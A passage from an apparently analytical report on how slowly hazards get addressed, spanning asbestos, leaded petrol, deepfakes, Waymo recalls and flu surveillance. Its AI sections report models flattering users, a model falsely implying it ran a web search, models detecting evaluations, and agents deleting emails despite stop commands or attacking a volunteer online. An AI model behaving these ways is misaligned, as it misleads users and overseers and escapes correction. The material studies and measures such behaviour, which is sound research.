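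So a popular, highly effective technology with little opposition takes about 35 years to go from first sale to near-universal use. Waiting for crash data took eight or nine of those years, while carmakers were already selling the technology.

### Asbestos and the evidence that always came too late

The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* collects histories of slow responses in two volumes (2001 and 2013). The introduction to the first volume opens with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who warned in 1898 about the "evil effects" of asbestos dust. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found its particles were jagged, like glass.

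Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* describes how people in authority neglected warnings about the material. A man with diseased lungs told his London doctor that he was the only one still alive of the ten people who had worked in his room at an asbestos factory. The doctor reported this to a government inquiry in 1906, but nobody checked the claim. In the same year, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths at a textile factory. The British government did not publish a proper survey until 1930, when it found the lung disease asbestosis in 66 percent of workers with at least 20 years in the job.

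Britain introduced dust controls a year later but barely enforced them, bringing two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The controls also covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and not the more dangerous work of installing asbestos insulation.

Lung cancer appears about 20 to 25 years after exposure to asbestos, and mesothelioma after about 40. Factories gradually became less dusty during those years, so whenever a study showed that workers were dying, companies could reply that those workers had breathed the dust of decades ago and that conditions had since improved. Testing that claim would take another 20 to 40 years, by which time conditions would have changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". It is an extreme form of staleness, because even a perfect count of deaths reflects working conditions from decades earlier.

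A study for Greenpeace estimated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have avoided about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. Greenpeace campaigned on such issues, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figure. But substitutes for most uses were available by the 1970s, so at least part of the delay was avoidable.

In the United States, the courts also delayed a ban on asbestos. Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* recounts that they took away much of the Environmental Protection Agency's authority over asbestos, while industry groups tried to discredit the science. Congress restored some of that authority in 2016, and the agency issued a ban in 2024.

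### Leaded petrol and the research that nobody did

Better data would probably have helped most in the case of leaded petrol. In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee date the first warning to 1922, when a chemist told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect along busy streets. General Motors replied that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead, but admitted that it had no experimental data.

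In 1924 the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead killed several workers who made it, and others began to hallucinate. The US government held a conference the following May that lasted less than seven hours. A committee then spent seven months studying 252 garage workers, drivers and factory workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might give a different result and strongly urged further research. The government never did any, and for the next 40 years the additive's manufacturer and General Motors funded and conducted all the studies.

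The industry's leading toxicologist, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. But the comparison group breathed the same air, so it had been exposed too. It was only in the 1960s and 1970s that independent scientists showed that people carried hundreds of times more lead than people had before the industrial revolution.

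An alternative to lead had existed from the start. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who developed leaded petrol, drove to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on petrol containing 30 percent alcohol. He told the engineers that it ran without knocking, the problem that lead would later be used to solve. By 1925 he was denying that any alternative existed.

### Were these cases chosen because they were slow?

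*Late Lessons* can't show how long the typical delay is, because its editors looked for cases in which people had ignored early warnings. People sometimes act on a warning quickly. When a German paediatrician warned in November 1961 that thalidomide caused birth defects, the manufacturer withdrew it from the German market within two weeks, though thousands of children had already been harmed. It helped that the injuries were unmistakable and that one company could simply stop selling the drug.

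Another objection is that most early warnings may be wrong, so acting on all of them would do more harm than good. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined 88 cases in which critics said regulators had acted against a risk that turned out not to exist. It found that only four qualified, including a 1977 requirement for US warning labels on the sweetener saccharin.

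Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, explain why they didn't count the rest as false alarms. About a third were real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, including mobile phones, the evidence was still unsettled. In others, no government had acted, as with the mistaken claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the criteria were questionable and that the study labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. The classification matters, because if every unsettled case proved to be a false alarm, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 33, or 38 percent of the total. The study also began with alleged mistakes rather than with all warnings, so it can't show what share of warnings are right, but it does show that critics' lists of overreactions are unreliable.

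One of the four genuine false alarms also shows how a slow last stage can lead to mistakes. In early 1976, twelve soldiers in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu and one died. The US government decided to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million people received the vaccine. No epidemic came, and the vaccination campaign led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger, but others thought distribution would take too long, as it had in the 1957 pandemic, when health workers gave only about a quarter of the doses before the massive outbreaks began.

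When a countermeasure takes months or years to spread, people have to commit to it on weak evidence or accept that it may arrive too late. A false alarm does much less harm if they can introduce the countermeasure quickly and reverse it just as quickly.

### Nine years of sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes came to public attention in December 2017, when the technology site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user was putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos.

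| Date | Event | Time since first report |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Reddit bans such videos | 2 months |
| July 2019 | Virginia's law against sharing intimate images begins to cover deepfakes | 19 months |
| May 2025 | The US Take It Down Act makes publishing them a federal crime | 7 years 5 months |
| May 2026 | Platforms in the United States must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | 8 years 5 months |
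| 2 December 2026 | The EU bans AI systems that make such images | 9 years |

Researchers knew fairly early how people were using deepfakes. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96 percent of them pornographic. Most of the delay came in the fourth stage. Many state laws on intimate images covered only real ones, and federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Civil liberties groups also warned that a 48-hour removal deadline would lead platforms to delete lawful material.

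The deadlock seems to have ended because cheap apps let pupils make fake nude pictures of their classmates, and because fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across the social network X in January 2024. Senators introduced the Take It Down Act that June, and it became law 11 months later.

The EU acted after another scandal. Around New Year 2026, X users were asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, to undress women in photographs, and it often did. EU legislators added a ban to an AI Act amendment they were already negotiating. The ban began to apply about 11 months after the scandal, so the legislative stage can be fairly short once there is enough political pressure. In both cases, a few notorious events created that pressure, while years of steadily growing harm had achieved much less.

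### Chatbots and self-harm

The response to chatbot self-harm cases was faster. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a companion chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October, in the first such US case to become widely known.

| Date | Event | Time since the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Character.AI announces new safety measures, including pop-ups with a crisis line | Same day |
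| August 2025 | The parents of a 16-year-old in California sue OpenAI | 10 months |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT | 11 months |
| November 2025 | New York's law on companion chatbots takes effect | 12 months |
| November 2025 | Character.AI stops open-ended chats for under-18s | 13 months |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect | 14 months |

Both state laws require companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The two laws came only a little over a year after this lawsuit, whereas New York's belt law came 14 years after Victoria's. The chatbots were much easier to change, the victims were identifiable teenagers, and the laws applied to a handful of companies instead of millions of drivers.

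These dates show how quickly people acted, but not how quickly the harm fell. Character.AI's first measures evidently weren't enough, since it removed the whole feature for teenagers a year later. OpenAI published measurements suggesting that ChatGPT's replies had improved, but no comparable figures exist for most other chatbots, and nobody has shown that either state law reduced self-harm. The timeline also starts with the lawsuit, so it leaves out the eight months before the public learned of the boy's death. The public probably wouldn't have connected his death with a chatbot if his mother hadn't gone through his phone.

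### Can a company fix software in days?

The best argument against applying these histories to AI is that they mostly concern physical objects. Nobody can fit stability control to 290 million cars overnight, but a company that runs its model on its own computers can replace it for every user at once, which shortens the fifth stage from decades to hours.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, to flatter people and agree with almost anything they said. It started to restore the previous version three days later and finished within about a day, faster than any carmaker has corrected a defect in hundreds of millions of products.

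But exposure accumulates quickly too. The harm a fault causes before someone fixes it is

extra harm = increase in the harm rate × exposure per day × days until the fix

A fast fix to a very popular system can still come too late for many people. The chatbot in the earlier invented example has 500 million conversations a day, or 2 billion in four days. A fault that harmed one extra person per million conversations would harm 2,000 people in that time.

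A quick fix also depends on the company finding the cause and deciding to act, and on the new software working. Waymo is a good test of all three because it owns its cars, knows which software each one runs and can update them remotely.

### Waymo's recalls

The table summarises five recalls. A recall of this kind is a formal safety notice to NHTSA, and the cars don't go back to a factory.

| Problem | First known event | Stopgap | New software in all cars |
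|---|---|---|---|
| Driving past stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | None listed | 17 November 2025 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Limits on freeway driving, from April | 29 June 2026 |
| Entering flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Avoiding risky roads and weather, same day | Not ready when Waymo filed the recall in May |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | No freeway driving, from November | Not ready by 30 November |
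| Misreading police officers directing traffic | A collision, date not given | None listed | 6 November 2026 |

A software update caused the school bus problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that Waymo released software in August 2025 that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. After the update, the software treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while its stop arm was still out. The feature that made cars move aside for buses existed before the update but had not caused this behaviour.

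Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. The company chose a fix on 30 October and had installed it in all 3,067 cars 18 days later, about eight weeks after the first known event. NHTSA noted that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week at the time, so its cars covered roughly 16 million miles in those eight weeks.

It is still unclear whether the fix worked. The Robot Report, a trade news site, describes a letter in which the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo had said its updates would solve the problem. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents in Austin from January 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix was adequate, because most of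 the incidents had come after Waymo finished installing it.

Waymo replies that it has had no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Later changes may have solved the problem, but citations depend on someone seeing a violation and reporting it. Installing the fix took less than two weeks, but finding out whether it worked has taken more than a year.

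The freeway recalls followed a similar course. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. New software reached every affected car by 29 June, 11 weeks after the first event.

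Waymo's cars entered closed lanes in eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. The company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but three days later three more cars entered lanes closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. It also filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a remedy. The new fault may differ from the old one, but the June fix didn't keep the cars out of closed lanes.

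Remote updates have still been valuable. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) notes that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. Waymo had also corrected how its cars respond to police officers before it filed that recall.

The fastest response was to stop doing the dangerous thing. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo slowed but still drove into a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the company began keeping its cars away from such roads in risky weather that same day. This matches Haddon's first strategy, not creating the hazard, and it works before anyone understands the fault. Character.AI took a similar step when it ended open-ended chats for teenagers. Both companies gave up something useful, which is probably why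 Character.AI waited until 13 months after the boy's mother sued.

### Software that people have already copied

None of this is possible when people run the software on their own computers. Anyone could download Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion, for example. In November 2022 the company released version 2.0, trained on data with most of the sexual images filtered out, but many users disliked it and kept using version 1.5. In 2023, researchers at Stanford found child sexual abuse images in the data used to train version 1.5. The publisher of version 1.5 removed the model from the main download site in August 2024, but by then people had made many copies and built other models from it.

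Fleet turnover can't solve this problem, because copied model files don't wear out. People may eventually abandon an old model for a better one, but those who want the old one for something the new one won't do have the least reason to switch.

Hosted services fall in between if the company keeps older versions available. When OpenAI improved ChatGPT's replies about self-harm, businesses that had built products on an earlier model didn't automatically get the improvement. Developers typically keep a model available for 12 to 16 months, so a fix that exists only in the new version could take over a year to reach everyone.

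Once people have copied a model, laws have to target something else. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, whichever program made them. The EU's ban can stop companies from selling undressing apps in Europe, but it can't remove a model that someone downloaded in 2022.

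## Can near misses and tests give earlier warning than harm data?

Waymo installed its school bus fix in under two weeks, but a year later regulators were still asking whether it had worked. They could find out sooner by counting something that happens more often than harm and predicts it. Near misses, crash-test scores and tests of an AI model before release are all substitute measures of this kind. (Researchers usually call them surrogates.)

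The harm rate is the product of two numbers:

harm rate = rate of the substitute event × share of those events that end in harm

If near misses are a thousand times as common as crashes, a fleet needs only about a thousandth of the miles to measure their rate as precisely as the crash rate. But the near-miss rate alone doesn't give the crash rate. Near misses can substitute for harm data only if places or systems with more near misses also have more harm, and if that relationship holds when the system changes, for example after a new software version or a countermeasure.

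A substitute measure can predict harm without harm falling when the measure improves. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack patients with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The drugs worked as intended on the heartbeats, but in 1989 a large trial found that patients taking the drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo.

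### Near misses on the road

Road engineers count traffic conflicts, in which two road users will collide unless one of them brakes or swerves. They usually measure how close the two came to colliding by time-to-collision, the distance between them divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time-to-collision of two seconds. John Hayward proposed a scale of this kind for near misses in 1972, and Christer Hydén developed the Swedish traffic conflicts technique, a method for observers at junctions, in his 1987 thesis.

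Traffic conflicts, or near misses, help predict crashes, but not well enough to replace other information. Glauz, Bauer and Migletz (1985) studied junctions around Kansas City and found that certain types of conflict predicted average crash rates almost as accurately as past crash records did. Gettman, Pu and colleagues (2008) found that simulated conflicts at 83 junctions explained about 41 percent of the variation in crashes, while a model that used only traffic volume explained 68 percent. A substitute measure is therefore worth collecting only if it improves on a simple prediction made without it.

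The share of conflicts that end in a crash also varies. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) notes that it is hard to ensure this ratio stays stable, and that a simple ratio provides little information about how crashes physically happen.

Analysts can use extreme value theory to estimate the share from conflicts, without crash records. As *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) explains, they take all conflicts below some time-to-collision, fit a curve to how quickly conflicts become rarer as that time gets shorter, and extend the curve to zero, where a conflict becomes a crash.

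Suppose analysts count conflicts with times below 1.5 seconds, and the amounts by which those times fall below the threshold follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.15 seconds. The share that reaches zero is then e^(−1.5/0.15), or about one in 22,000. If the average is really 0.165 seconds, the share is about one in 8,900, so a 10 percent error in the average changes the predicted number of crashes by a factor of about 2.5. The method also treats a crash as a near miss that went slightly further, which may be wrong for a driver who has fallen asleep and never brakes.

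### Is there a fixed ratio of minor to major accidents?

The best-known claim about near misses comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he wrote that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with no injury. Many safety managers concluded that if they reduced the minor accidents, the major ones would fall in proportion.

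Nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's original records are not available. It also can't be the same for every hazard, since a fall from a roof is far more likely to kill than a fall on a wet floor. Minor and major accidents often have different causes. BP's refinery in Texas City had a low rate of worker injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. The injury rate mostly reflected accidents such as slips and falls, so it gave no warning that a tower might overflow with fuel.

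Waymo's record shows how much the ratio of injury crashes to serious crashes can change with the technology. In the places where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every serious one, while Waymo has had 61 for every serious one. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious crashes, more than three times the actual number. Here the ratio would have overestimated the harm, but a new system could just as well have few minor crashes and unusually bad major ones, and then the ratio would underestimate it.

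### How close did a reactor come to disaster?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates how dangerous each event was instead of relying on a fixed ratio. It set up its precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) generally defines a precursor as an event that raised the probability of reactor core damage by at least one in a million, or after which that probability was at least one in a million. If either figure is at least one in 1,000, the NRC calls the precursor significant and reports it to Congress.

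On 10 August 2020 a storm knocked out all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down, and two diesel generators supplied emergency power for about 25 hours. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, and operators bypassed the strainer.

The reactor's core was undamaged. The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) asked how likely damage was, given the storm and everything that actually went wrong, if the remaining equipment and staff had failed with their usual probabilities. The answer is a sum over every chain of failures that ends in damage:

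P(core damage | storm) = P(chain 1 | storm) + P(chain 2 | storm) + …

In the most likely chain, both generators fail, both high-pressure cooling systems fail, and operators can't restore power within 30 minutes. The probability of all the chains together is 0.0008, or one in 1,250, and this chain accounts for about 35 percent of it. Without the portable pumps and generators the plant kept as further backup, the total probability would have been about ten times as high.

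That probability is very rough, because the analysts had little experience of how reliable portable equipment is and assumed it would fail three times as often as permanent equipment. Still, the calculation revealed a danger that a count of mistakes would have missed. In its *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*, the NRC noted that the emergency systems had kept working and that inspectors had found no violations.

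Near misses also differ greatly in importance. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two of which account for about 65 percent of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about as much risk as 67 of the others. A count of near misses could therefore fall in a year when the risk rose sharply.

The estimated probabilities of core damage are difficult to check. The NRC has identified seven significant precursors since June 1985, the latest at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. Their estimated probabilities add up to about 0.03, so we would expect none to have ended in core damage. But even if every true probability had been ten times higher, the chance of no damage would still have been 73 percent. The method therefore depends on engineers knowing which pumps and generators keep a fault from becoming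 an accident, and how often each one fails. Doing the same for an AI agent that nearly deleted a hospital's records would require knowing how often staff notice a deletion command in time and how often the backups work.

Aviation relies more on people's own accounts. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA started a confidential reporting programme in 1976 to fill that gap. A single report can reveal a hazard, but the number of reports is a poor guide to how common the hazard is, because pilots choose what to report.

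### Crash tests and the cars built to pass them

Crash tests are probably the most successful substitute measure in road safety. IIHS compared its ratings with road deaths and found that drivers of cars with the top rating in its original frontal test were 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the bottom rating. For its original side test, drivers of top-rated cars were 70 percent less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side, again compared with drivers of bottom-rated cars.

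But carmakers know what the tests are. In 2012 IIHS added a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened their cars to pass it. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had the top rating for the driver's side. Only one did well enough for a top rating. Several manufacturers had made real improvements, but mainly on the side IIHS tested.

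A test also becomes less useful once almost every car passes it. By the end of the 2010s, nearly all new cars had the top rating in the IIHS side test, but people were still dying in side crashes, so IIHS introduced a harder version in 2021. AI developers can improve their scores on a published test much faster than a carmaker can redesign a door, so AI tests probably need replacing more often.

### Simulating the dangerous moments

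A simulation can cover many more situations than a crash test, but if it reproduces ordinary driving, almost none of them will be dangerous. Importance sampling solves this by producing dangerous situations much more often than they really occur, then giving each result a smaller weight to compensate.

In an invented example, one in 1,000 drivers who change lanes in front of an automated car cuts in very close. The car hits one in 100 of those drivers and never hits drivers who leave more room. The crash rate is therefore one in 100,000 lane changes, so an ordinary simulation would need about 10 million lane changes to produce 100 crashes.

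Suppose half of the simulated drivers cut in very close. Close cut-ins are then 500 times as common as in real driving, so each crash counts as only 1/500 of a crash. 20,000 simulated lane changes would include 10,000 close ones and produce 100 crashes. The estimated rate is 100 × (1/500) ÷ 20,000, or one in 100,000 again, but it takes 500 times fewer simulations.

In general, if *f*(*x*) is the probability of situation *x* in real traffic and *f*\*(*x*) is its probability in the simulation, then

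crash rate = average of [*c*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)/*f*\*(*x*)]

where *c*(*x*) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The simulation must include every situation that can lead to a crash, because no weight can restore one that never appears.

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, applied this to slower cars that cut in front of an automated one. They used recordings of 403,581 lane changes from ordinary driving in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to model the other car's speed, the gap it left and how quickly that gap was closing. A search procedure then chose the skewed probabilities that made the estimates converge fastest.

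The table shows how far the car would have to drive to estimate each rate to within 20 percent, with 80 percent confidence.

| Event | Ordinary driving | Accelerated simulation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (the cars come too close) | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,770 times |
| Crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 times |
| Moderate or worse injury | 47.0 million miles | 2,530 miles | 18,600 times |

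Importance sampling accounts for only part of the speed-up. For conflicts, it reduced the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The rest came from leaving out the uneventful driving between lane changes, more than seven miles each time.

The result also depends on narrow assumptions. It covers one kind of crash, with drivers from one city who are assumed to keep a constant speed as they change lanes. The automated car is also a model, with a braking system based on tests of a 2011 Volvo, and Zhao and colleagues warn that it may not represent the real system well. If people cut in more aggressively once they learn that automated cars always brake, the weights will be wrong, and running more simulations would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

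For systems that change quickly, though, simulation has the advantage of speed. After a software update, a company can rerun the same lane changes in hours instead of waiting for millions of miles of new driving.

### Predicting how a chatbot will behave

AI developers test their models before release, but the scores can be a poor guide to how the models behave in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on standard tests as the more reliable models.

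The best evidence on whether any test can do better comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about a search. After each release, they ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model to see how accurate the predictions had been.

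When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time, and 92 percent of the time for banned content alone. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, but in only three of the nine where it didn't. As with traffic conflicts, a simple prediction was hard to beat, but a prediction that rates won't change can't be used to warn that a new model is worse.

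The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the test setup and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

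These rates measure misbehaviour, not harm. A wrong claim to have searched the web may do no harm, and nobody has measured how often such claims do. The same automatic checks also produced both the prediction and the result, so if they miss some kind of deception both times, the prediction still looks good. The method would probably miss rare disasters too, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

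Outsiders can't read OpenAI's logs, but a test with public data gave encouraging results. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting estimates correctly predicted which of two GPT-5 models would behave better 64 percent of the time. They were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. People's requests to chatbots seem to go out of date more slowly than the chatbots do.

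The checks after release are also useful on their own, because they measure the rate of misbehaviour across a known number of conversations. They covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, but left out business customers, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file. For the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of that variation. A developer that measures misbehaviour only when it releases a model would miss these shifts.

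### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. An AI model might learn to detect tests and behave better during them without anyone intending it.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked whether each one was a test. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

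Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In 1.2 to 26.8 percent of cases where it was tested for scheming or cheating, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did this in 0.018 percent of real conversations. This awareness also seemed to influence its decisions more often in those tests than in simulated conversations. When the researchers started from real conversations, all their measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the level in real use.

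Other developers have begun to make similar comparisons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the Beam model mentioned being tested about as often in safety tests as in ordinary use, except in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards. This result is encouraging, but it covers only what the model wrote. A model that rarely mentions being tested may still be able to recognize a test. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test when asked, but it mentioned being tested in a minority of cases at most.

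### Misbehaving agents on social media

Real use avoids most of this problem, if somebody can observe it. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for evidence in what people post about AI agents. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the user or developer wants, and also counted behaviour that was only covert or only contrary to instructions. They searched X for five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, in four steps:

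1. They collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting deception or shock, and that included an image or a link to a conversation.
2. A cheap language model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5.
4. They merged posts about the same event, which left 698 separate cases.

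In one case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In the highest-scoring case, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a popular software library. Most of the harm was minor or reversible, so the 698 cases include both incidents and near misses. The AI Incident Database had recorded only a small fraction of them, probably because journalists seldom report minor harm such as a deleted folder.

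Cases rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, so growing interest in the topic doesn't fully explain the increase. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that, without a measure of exposure, they can't tell from the posts whether agents became more likely to misbehave. Several popular agents came out during those months, so people may have been using agents more.

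The sample is also far from typical, because X has many programmers and AI enthusiasts, and people who use agents at work often can't publish what happened. Users can't post about deception they don't notice, so the method is likely to miss the most skilful scheming.

The total depends heavily on the scoring as well. Of the 698 cases, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cutoff of 6 would have left 182. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and the model agreed with their joint verdict slightly better than they agreed with each other. But 52 posts are too few to rule out a small error rate, which matters when fewer than one post in 200 qualifies. If the model wrongly passed one post in 500, about 370 of the 895 would be false alarms. (False alarms at a constant rate would have grown only as fast as the posts themselves, so they couldn't explain the fivefold rise.)

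Many cases could also be honest mistakes. An agent that says it has saved a file when it hasn't may be deceiving its user or may have lost track of what it did. The scoring instructions favoured the innocent explanation in doubtful cases, but a screenshot often doesn't show which explanation is right.

The posts are good evidence that certain behaviours happen outside laboratories, and they arrive much faster than news reports. Only developers can test whether the number of posts tracks the true rate of misbehaviour, by comparing posts about their agents with their own logs month by month. When Abraham and colleagues made a similar comparison for driverless cars, the news reports hardly matched the official collision records.

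## How does disease surveillance cope with pathogens that keep changing?

Health agencies have no complete record of influenza cases to check their estimates against, because most people who catch it never take a test. The virus also changes every year, so antibodies against an old strain may not bind to a new one. The agencies still update the vaccine on a fixed schedule, and they can roughly estimate how well it works within weeks of the start of a season. During the COVID-19 pandemic they learned even faster. Some of their methods would work for AI, but others rely on features of viruses that AI systems don't share.

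### A year of influenza

The yearly cycle starts when doctors at selected clinics and hospitals, called sentinel sites, swab patients with flu-like symptoms according to a fixed rule. *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance* (Lucaccioni, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes Spanish hospitals that test every eligible patient on one or two days a week. If doctors chose whom to test, they would probably pick the sickest patients, and the samples would show which viruses make people very ill rather than which are common.

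A sample collected this way can be small. *Northern Hemisphere 2025/26 influenza vaccine effectiveness* reports on 25 sentinel hospitals in Suzhou, China, where nearly half of 8,455 patients with flu-like illness had influenza. The researchers sequenced viruses from only 44 randomly selected positive samples, and 95 percent belonged to a new branch called subclade K. With so few samples, the true share could have been from about 85 to 99 percent, but subclade K would be dominant at any share in that range.

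Virologists use sequencing to place each virus on a family tree. They name a branch once its members share a characteristic set of mutations, especially in haemagglutinin, the surface protein that most protective antibodies recognise. Subclade K descends from branch J.2.4 and has seven further changes in haemagglutinin.

Laboratories then test whether antibodies to the vaccine strain recognise the new virus. They obtain these antibodies from ferrets infected with that strain. Influenza viruses make red blood cells clump together, and antibodies that recognise the virus prevent this. Technicians keep halving the concentration of antibodies until the cells clump again. The titre is the highest dilution that still prevents clumping, so a titre of 320 means the antibodies prevented it when diluted to one part in 320.

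The World Health Organization (WHO) brings experts together every February to choose strains for the northern hemisphere's next flu vaccine, and every September for the southern hemisphere's. They review genetic data, antibody tests and reports of flu activity (WHO, 2026). The data come from about 130 national flu centres, according to CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota.

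National and regional regulators make the final decision on the vaccine's composition. The European Medicines Agency's *EU recommendations for the seasonal influenza vaccine composition for the season 2026/2027* (2026) came out a month after WHO's. Manufacturers need roughly six months to produce the vaccine, mostly in hens' eggs, so experts must decide in February what people will need in October. During the season, researchers measure how well the vaccine works, and the experts use the results at their next February meeting.

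### Subclade K arrives too late

In 2025 this schedule failed to produce a well-matched vaccine. The mismatch was in the part of the vaccine against H3N2, one of the two types of influenza A that commonly circulate in people. (The other is H1N1.)

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | WHO chooses a J.2 virus for the northern 2025–26 vaccine |
| June 2025 | The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first identifies subclade K |
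| 26 September 2025 | WHO chooses a J.2.4 virus for the southern 2026 vaccine |
| 20 November 2025 | Researchers in England publish early estimates of how well the northern vaccine works |
| 27 February 2026 | WHO chooses a subclade K virus for the northern 2026–27 vaccine |
| Autumn 2026 | Northern countries start using that vaccine |

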